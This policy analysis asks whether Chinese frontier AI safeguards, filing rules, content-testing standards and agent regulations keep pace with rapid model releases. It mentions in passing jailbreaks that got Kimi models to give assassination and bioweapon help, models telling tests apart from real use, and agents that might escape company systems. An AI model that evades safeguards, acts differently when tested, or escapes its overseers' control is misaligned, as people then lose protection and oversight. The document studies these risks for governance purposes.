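# Are China's safety and security practices for frontier AI models keeping pace with deployment?

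## What is being compared, and how

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Chinese companies build capable models and release them quickly. They released 16 in a single month of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, while the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic was urging the industry to slow down. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun says Beijing puts equal emphasis on AI development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). That statement is hard to check because the Chinese word for security also means safety, and because safeguards can keep pace with a technology in more than one sense.

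### The developers and their models

A hosted model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) adds that a fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data. It describes the top US models as mostly closed and the comparable Chinese ones as mostly open.

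Nine Chinese developers matter most for the comparison. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies with AI divisions. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun are younger firms that mainly build models.

| Developer | Main models | Usual way of releasing them |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Open weights for much of the family, with hosted versions alongside |
| ByteDance | Doubao, Seed | Hosted for the main Doubao models; open weights for a separate series, Seed-OSS |
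| Tencent | Hunyuan | Some models hosted only, others with open weights |
| Baidu | ERNIE | Hosted only until 2025; since then open weights for some flagship models |
| DeepSeek | V series | Open weights, plus a hosted service |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Open weights, plus a hosted service |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | GLM | Mostly open weights |
| MiniMax | M series | Mostly open weights |
| StepFun | Step | Some models hosted only, others with open weights |

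*China's GenAI race shifts to open source ecosystems* (Wang, 2026) describes open release as a competitive strategy that Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai share. Baidu adopted this strategy late, after a period of keeping its models closed (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

Some developers launch a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at about the same time and promised to publish the weights later. "Tested before release" could therefore mean tested before the launch or tested before the weights are published. A developer might finish a test after the launch but still before publishing the weights, which it cannot undo.

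The US developers in this comparison, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their leading models on their own servers. Part of any difference in safeguards will come from that choice, and would appear between two American companies that chose differently. Where the evidence allows, it is fairer to compare Chinese hosted services with American ones, and Chinese open-weight models with the open-weight models that OpenAI, Google and Meta have published.

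### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose model into stages, and developers can add safeguards at nearly every one. They first gather and clean huge amounts of text and other data, and can remove material on dangerous subjects. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. With each mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no particular purpose. In post-training, developers refine it, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising those they do not. The same method can teach a model to refuse a request for help with a weapon.

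The public usually uses a system built around a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. A filter in such a system can block a harmful question before it reaches the model, or block the answer before it reaches the user. Once the system is in use, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and correct faults.

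Filters and monitoring of this kind stay on the developer's servers. The weights include learned refusals, but anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall the download. The same model can therefore have different protections depending on how a person accesses it. DeepSeek, best known for its open weights, also sells access through its own interface. Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reported a public test of the V4-Flash interface in July 2026.

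Developers test a model during post-training and again before release. In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators check whether the model could materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological attack. In red-teaming, they attack the model, often with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Refusal rates alone don't show whether a model has dangerous capabilities, because a model may refuse to share dangerous knowledge it has, or comply with every request but lack the knowledge to help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues warn that results from either kind of test do not reliably predict what happens in real use. Models also now distinguish tests from ordinary use more often than they used to.

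### One word for safety and security

Where English has "safety" and "security", Chinese normally has one word, *anquan* (安全). Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, distinguishes safety, which concerns the harm a system might do to its surroundings, from security, which concerns the harm its surroundings might do to the system. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English speakers could see a change of mission in the new name, but the two names are the same when translated with *anquan*.

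Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's cybersecurity school, argues that the overlap causes problems in engineering as well as in conversation. In his example, the makers of a self-driving car claim to have countered every hazard they identified. An attacker can undermine that claim by planting a doctored software update. But reviewers who read only of an *anquan* problem may recheck the hazard list without asking how the car verifies its updates.

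Translators differ on whether to use "safety" or "security" in the English titles of Chinese AI standards and frameworks. The drafters of a 2025 national standard for generative AI services used "security" in its English title. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "safety" on the ground that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee responsible for that standard, chose "safety" for the English version of its 2024 governance framework, which is reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024).

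Neither "safety" nor "security" describes the 2025 standard well. Its appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", ranging from incitement to subvert state power to pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the others concern commercial violations and individual rights. The list does not include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or loss of control, which is when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. But the standard also requires providers to check their models for hidden backdoors, which is cybersecurity in the usual sense. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows the field, observed in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the first national standards of this kind covered current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

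Official guidance uses the word *anquan* even more broadly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, a non-binding document, covers content control as well as weapons misuse, the abuse of open-weight models and loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025). TC260 published version 3.0 in September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of generative AI services (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). This version even counts supply chains cut by foreign export controls among AI's inherent risks, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews. For frontier models,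 *anquan* can therefore mean content control, cybersecurity, protection against misuse or preventing loss of control, and a Chinese official may well mean several of these at once.

A pledge from December 2024 led to this kind of confusion. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, promised to test their models for what the English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and Western developers think alike about preventing catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project objected that ten of the seventeen had contributed to the new national standards, which list political content as the first risk. On his reading, a company could red-team its model thoroughly and keep its promise as the regulator understands it without ever checking whether the model helps anyone build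 a weapon.

Colville's evidence doesn't show that the signatories were thinking only of content control, since a firm can help draft a content standard and study catastrophic risks in the same year. But the word "safety" alone is not enough to support Singer's reading. We can settle the question only by looking at the list of what a company tested for.

### What "keeping pace" could mean

Keeping pace could mean that safety work grows as fast as capability does. This standard can make companies that started late look better than they are, because one that goes from one safety researcher to three has tripled its effort. A stricter standard is readiness, which requires the tests and safeguards a model needs to be in place before each release, regardless of how fast they grew. Keeping pace can also mean parity, where Chinese developers do what the leading US developers do.

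A developer can pass one of these and fail another. The figures below are invented and cover one year at two Chinese companies and one leading US company.

| | Company A | Company B | US leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score, start to end of year | 20 to 40 | 20 to 40 | 30 to 60 |
| Safety staff, start to end of year | 10 to 30 | 40 to 40 | 100 to 200 |
| Models released | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Models tested for dangerous capabilities before release | 2 | 4 | 4 |

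Company A doubled its capability score and tripled its safety staff, so it meets the growth standard, but it fails badly on readiness because it released six of its eight models without testing them. Company B tested every model before release but fails on growth because it added no safety staff while its models became twice as capable. Whether B is at parity with the US leader depends on the measure, since B tested a larger share of its models (100% against 80%) but has a fifth of the safety staff. The US leader released one model untested, so a company could match it exactly and still fail on readiness.

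Parity is also harder to define because Chinese models trail the best US ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Chinese developers could be held to what US developers do today, or to what they did when their own models were at the same level. The danger of misuse depends largely on what a model can do, which favours the second, easier standard. But testing methods have since improved, and later developers can adopt published methods instead of inventing their own, which favours the first.

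Guo's "equal emphasis" does not match any of these standards, because a government can stress two goals equally in its speeches and still pursue one harder. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. Of the three senses, readiness bears most directly on harm, especially for open-weight models, since a developer cannot add a missing safeguard to copies that other people already hold.

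### Four kinds of evidence

Written rules show what a government demands and, if they are binding, what a company risks by ignoring them, but they do not show whether companies comply. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) says it is unclear how closely Chinese firms will follow the standards as they rush to build new models. It adds that the standards body often delays publishing the full text of new standards for months, so outsiders may not know what those standards require.

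Company statements come closer to practice. According to Mint, DeepSeek says it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, Alibaba lists safety and human oversight among its principles, and Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. Customers and regulators can hold companies to such statements, but they are weak evidence of what happened to any particular model, and the ambiguity of *anquan* makes them weaker. Readers cannot tell from DeepSeek's statement alone whether its assessments deal with biological weapons or with politically sensitive answers.

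Published test results, often in a system card that accompanies a model, are better evidence because others can compare the numbers and sometimes reproduce them. The developer still chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it may have tested an earlier version than the one it released.

Outside testers make those choices instead of the developer, and open weights make outside testing easier because researchers can download a model without asking permission. However, a test on bare weights leaves out the hosted service's filters, so it may make ordinary users look less protected than they are. Each test also covers only the risk the testers chose to examine. Colville asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and two of the three gave stock replies that named none. This is useful evidence about content control but not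 about misuse. Mint also mentions that Moonshot began a review after researchers got Kimi models to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. One such success proves that a safeguard can fail, but testers need many attempts under equal conditions to learn how often it fails or whether a rival's model would do better.

Much safety work may never appear in any of these forms. Bengio and colleagues note, of developers in general, that the public knows little about how most advanced models are developed, safeguarded and evaluated, partly because companies protect trade secrets. A Chinese developer that publishes no results from dangerous-capability tests may have run none, or may have kept the results private. Outside testers can sometimes show that a released model's safeguards were inadequate, whatever its developer did in private, by finding that it readily gives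 working help with a serious attack.

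## How fast Chinese models are improving and spreading

Whether safeguards are ready in time depends on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive and how often developers release new models. By most 2026 estimates, Chinese models reach a given level of capability four to eight months after the best US ones. From June to August 2026, Chinese developers launched at least one new flagship model every month. Adoption is harder to measure. Hundreds of millions of people in China use chatbots, and developers around the world have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. But there is much less evidence that AI has changed how Chinese workplaces and public services run.

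### The lag behind US models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method borrowed from school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions (CAISI, 2026). Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

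On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

By DeepSeek's own results, the lag is only about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for them. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%.

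Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That lag appears two months shorter than DeepSeek's, but this is weak evidence of a trend because CAISI had changed some of its benchmarks in between, and GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and dates each model by its public release. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

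Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind US models differ partly because models arrive in jumps. Suppose US models score 100 in January and 120 in May, and a Chinese model scores 110 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the US model it has beaten and four months behind the one it has yet to reach. A straight line through the US scores gives a lag of six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 prefers a fitted line for this reason.

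The evidence on whether the lag has shrunk is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 narrow cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, while V4 Pro had a five-month gap. In the institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. However, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index. Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) compared open and closed models from any country on general capability, and found that the average gap had grown slightly from the three months Epoch reported in October 2025.

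Reports that give the gap as a percentage make it look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap on LiveBench fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4. It is hard to tell from a difference of about two points how long the gap would take to close. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

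Reactions to single launches have also gone further than later evidence supports. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3 then ranked third on benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. By September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), and a joint US-UK evaluation had placed it well below the newest US models on cyber tasks. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported, the best Chinese model on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A change in the index's method explains some of that difference.

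In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind US models, with six months as his best guess. He added that "the months are denser now", meaning that progress has sped up, so a six-month lag is a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Taken together, the estimates are consistent with a lag that narrows when a strong Chinese model appears and widens again when US developers respond, rather than one that shrank steadily during 2026.

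Release dates may also understate the US lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch's average because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. If so, US developers also have more time to test a finished model before release. The article also cites the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, which estimates that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese developers, enough for a 13-month lead. By that estimate, Chinese developers recover about half of the lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

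The lag gives Chinese developers time to see which capabilities caused alarm in the United States and prepare tests for them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built earlier in 2026, was the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and it expects a Chinese equivalent within months. But Chinese developers have about half a year to prepare, and many will then publish their models' weights.

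### Flagship releases in 2026

In the weeks before Chinese New Year on 17 February, nearly every leading Chinese developer except DeepSeek released a flagship model, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. They expected DeepSeek to launch V4 before the holiday and did not want to be overshadowed, but DeepSeek did not preview it until April.

The table starts with that preview. Its date for Kimi K3, 16 July, comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026); Xinhua gives 17 July. The date for GLM-5.3 comes from Yicai's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*, and the date for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Colville, who now follows Chinese AI for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

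| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | DeepSeek | |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | About two months after V4 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 30 days after GLM-5.2 |
| July | Qwen3.8-Max (preview) | Alibaba | About the same time as Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 29 days after Kimi K3 |
| September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Three to seven weeks after GLM-5.3 |
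| 5 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights) | Moonshot AI | Five to nine weeks after V4.1 Flash |

Regulators and outside testers have to keep up with releases from all these companies, while each developer has longer between its own models. At Z.ai, 59 days passed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. At Moonshot, 112 days passed between the launch of Kimi K3 and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights.

Risk can rise sharply between minor versions of a model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it through further post-training, particularly in coding and cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cybersecurity benchmark, up from 33 for its predecessor. A developer that tested only the earlier version would not have measured this increase.

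The pace of mid-2026 may not last. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its planned releases because new US rules have cut its access to advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

### Use inside China

ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours. A failure of its safeguards could therefore affect many people, though ChatGPT has more than twice that many users every week.

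The government's register of generative AI offers another measure, since providers must file a public service before they launch it. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, examined more than 6,000 records dating up to November 2025 and explains in *China's AI Landscape* that the register is a poor guide to the pace of development. It lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and most updates never appear. It also leaves out systems that companies use only internally, military research and services offered abroad. Registration usually takes two to five months, so a surge in use shows up late. Many services filed in 2025 were existing models that companies had put to a new use, and the number of such filings rose in the months after DeepSeek released R1.

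In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative to spread AI through science, industry, public services, government and other fields. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), the initiative made adoption across the economy the organising principle of Chinese AI policy. The State Council wants new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It wants China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

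Outsiders often read such targets as things China has already done. In a later essay, Qian argues that much of the talk of a Chinese advantage in AI rests on "mistaking ambitions as achievements", and that people often make this mistake when reading central policy documents. A related mistake is to generalize about the whole country from a few striking examples. Qian is disputing the claim that the United States cannot risk regulating AI because China is winning, but her point applies equally to the assumption that Chinese deployment has already outpaced its safeguards.

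Her study of the register supports the argument in the case of public bodies. She counted five medical assistants at public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants at state-controlled banks among the services that state-affiliated institutions had filed. Only three entries resembled agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human intervention. Most of the rest were narrow chatbots. She concluded that state bodies had done only a small part of what AI Plus calls for.

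The records stop three months after AI Plus began, before 2026 brought models far better at working as agents. The register also wouldn't include an agent that a factory or bank uses only for its own staff, so the small number of agents listed doesn't show that businesses rarely use them.

More recent figures also point to uneven adoption. Colville thinks AI use in daily life is probably still fairly low. He cites an estimate by the news outlet Jiemian that 15% of the catering industry uses AI, with a projected rise to 50% by 2028. That projection is below the State Council's target of 70% by 2027, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

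On 24 October 2026 the State Council issued opinions on keeping AI Plus "employment-friendly". According to Colville's summary, it called for a steady and cautious approach to how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI. It said authorities should favour AI in dangerous jobs and in fields short of workers, and should require a job-risk assessment before approving projects likely to cause major employment shocks. Shortly afterwards, social media users threatened to boycott the chilli sauce maker Lao Gan Ma over claims, which the company denies, that an AI inspection system had cut its quality-control staff from 600 to 48.

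These opinions could slow deployment and so give safety work more time, but their purpose is to protect jobs. An AI system that replaced no workers could pass a job-risk assessment even if its safeguards were very weak.

### Spread abroad

Chinese models have spread well beyond China through open weights. Luong reports that by March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. By August, people had downloaded Qwen models nearly a billion times, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

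Low prices help Chinese models spread. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-5.2, although Artificial Analysis gave both the same overall score. The price advantage varies by task. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks but up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

Download and derivative counts don't measure how many people use a model. One company may download the same model many times, and many derivatives may get almost no use, but a single download can support a product with millions of customers. The number of derivatives matters for safety mainly because each is a separate model whose safeguards may differ from those Alibaba tested.

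Chinese developers could also release fewer new model weights. Alibaba has offered its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own interface. Tom's Hardware notes that smaller Western developers are starting to match Chinese models that are small enough for people to run on their own machines.

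## What Chinese law requires before and after release

China's main binding AI rules apply when a company offers a service to the public. Before launch, the company must test its model, mostly for forbidden content, and let regulators try it. None of these rules requires further tests when a model becomes good at hacking or biology. Regulators are drafting a mandatory standard for agents that would cover their actions as well as their answers, but only in products offered to the public.

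### How a company files a service

The filing requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, regulators apply this phrase to all typical chatbots and image generators, including those offered through an API, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and found that procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing, so some details may be out of date.

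A company normally begins with an algorithm filing at the central CAC, which is largely a formality. Regulators created this system in 2022 for recommendation algorithms and gave providers ten working days after launch to file. Public generative AI services then go through a second, much harder filing at the CAC's provincial office before launch. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement.

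The consultancy guide AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* says the full filing procedure applies to models that a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently. An app that calls an already filed model through an API can instead use a lighter registration, which the local or provincial authority handles, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant on DeepSeek's own API would therefore need only the registration, but it would need a full filing if it downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the model itself.

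For a full filing, the company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its data annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It normally runs the tests behind these documents itself. It may hire an outside agency, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, reports that industry insiders said essentially nobody did.

The company also gives provincial regulators test accounts to try the model before launch. If regulators dislike the results, the company fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing but did not identify the agencies. Sources disagreed on whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to Beijing.

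Acceptance allows the company to offer the service to the public in mainland China. Regulators had accepted 190 models by August 2024. They publish only successful filings, and a company that falls short can keep trying, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

### The tests in the national standard

The self-assessment follows the national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is "recommended", so it is not binding by itself. AI Safety in China explains that providers have to follow it in practice because, when they file, they must submit the keyword lists and test questions it describes.

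The standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) groups 31 risks into five categories and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Category | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
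| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 |

Providers put these questions to the model in one test and measure its refusals in two others. The sizes below are minimums.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
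| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The questions that a model should not refuse cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. Providers must update all three banks at least monthly. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

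If a provider checks the minimum sample of 1,000 answers, a service can pass with 100 unacceptable ones, because the pass mark is 90%. Its model can also answer 15 of the 300 sampled questions that it should refuse, and refuse 15 of the 300 that it should answer, without failing.

The 90% is also an average across all the risks, with no pass mark for any single one. If a provider writes as few questions as the standard permits, the promotion of terrorism accounts for 50 of the 2,000 general questions, or about 25 in a random sample of 1,000. It accounts for 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse, or about 12 in a sample of 300. A model could fail every terrorism question and still pass both tests, because it would use up only about 25 of its 100 permitted failures in the general test and about 12 of its 15 in the refusal test.

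Regulators would probably be stricter than this. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, told clients that provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the standard does, and recommended a refusal rate of at least 97%. At 97%, a model may miss only nine of the 300 questions, so the 12 terrorism failures would be enough to fail it. The 90% mark applies to the model's answers before the provider's filters remove anything, so users should see fewer unacceptable answers than testers do.

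The tests reveal little about how well a model resists jailbreaks. Bit Wise pointed out that the 2024 draft relied on simple questions and answers and did not require red-teaming. The final version keeps that format. It requires providers to monitor user input for adversarial attacks, but a model does not have to withstand such attacks to pass.

Providers must check their training data too. If more than 5% of a sample from a source contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, they may not use that source. After filtering, they must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

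### Duties after launch, and what filing leaves out

Once a service is running, the provider must have enough monitoring staff for the service's size and a channel for complaints. It must detect illegal requests and set rules for suspending users who make them repeatedly. It must also deal promptly with any safety problem that monitoring finds and improve the model. According to Bit Wise, regulators also appear to stay in contact with providers after launch, as they do with other online platforms.

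The rules are weaker for new versions of a model. The Standardization Administration of China tells providers to repeat their safety assessment in-house after "important" updates, but it does not define an important update. The register doesn't make up for this, because it lists whole families of models rather than individual versions. Regulators had meant one part of it to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers refiled, and only in 2022 and 2023.

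Kimi K3.1 Pro's cybersecurity score, for example, jumped with the update. If Moonshot considered the update important, the standard called for a new in-house assessment. But Moonshot could have completed that assessment perfectly without measuring the model's new hacking ability, because none of the standard's 31 risks concerns hacking ability.

Because filing covers only public services, a developer can also run a powerful model inside the company for months without filing. This is a serious omission for agents, which can damage the company's own systems or escape from them before any public launch. It matters less for forbidden content, because nobody outside the company sees the model's answers.

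Research and open release also fall outside the rules. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still have to file because they also run hosted services, but a developer that only published weights would not have to.

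### From delayed launches to routine registration

In 2023, Chinese regulators made companies wait to release chatbots until safeguards were ready, although the safeguards were mainly for content. Companies delayed launches for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, and released several major products after these took effect in August, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment puts the delays at three to six months in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, a podcast interview from summer 2026.

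Observers disagreed on whether filing amounted to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators ran the process more like a licensing regime, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account for the period up to mid-2024, since regulators could try a service before launch and block it. Sheehan now says the process has become more like registration.

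The CAC had practical reasons to ease the filing process. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' compliance costs.

Sheehan says compliance still takes many hours of staff time, the overwhelming majority of it spent on political content, social issues and other content control. He cites no survey or company records, but the standard has a similar emphasis. If a provider writes the minimum number of questions for each risk, 850 out of 1,130 concern socialist values or discrimination. The required keywords cover only those two categories. A Chinese developer may therefore have a large compliance team in which nobody studies cyberattacks or biological weapons.

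### The Cybersecurity Law and the new rules for agents

China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, and to improving ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia AI reads the article as a policy signal, because it belongs to a chapter on what the state will do to promote cybersecurity. On this reading, it creates no new binding obligations for AI developers and does not directly address the use of AI in cyberattacks.

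The agent policy of May 2026 is more detailed. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued it as the Implementation Opinions on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls guidelines. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as reasons for the policy. It also presents the policy as a step towards the AI Plus initiative's adoption targets.

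Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the policy, which divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's permission, and those that the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over what agents do on their own.

Oversight depends on where people use an agent and what harm it could do. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday uses such as office work and entertainment, the policy relies mainly on companies' self-assessments, reporting, and rules set by platforms and the industry. A medical agent could face testing and a recall, while an office agent running on the same model might need only a self-assessment.

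The policy guides government agencies and indicates what companies may face later, but it does not bind developers directly. CNA reports that it requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. In the translation, however, this passage is part of a programme for developing better tools, and it sets no deadline, test or penalty for any company. The passage on filing and recalls gives tasks to regulators, who are to carry them out under existing laws and standards.

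A mandatory standard could make parts of the policy binding. In July 2026 the national standards authority approved a project to write basic security requirements for agent applications, according to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), a report from a Chinese telecommunications newspaper. China Mobile, a national electronics standards institute and CNCERT/CC, the national cyber emergency response centre, lead the drafting. The report describes the standard as the world's first mandatory national standard for agent safety, and says it responds to dangers including information leaks, excessive permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent. The drafters want requirements that testers can check and regulators can use to decide which products may enter the market.

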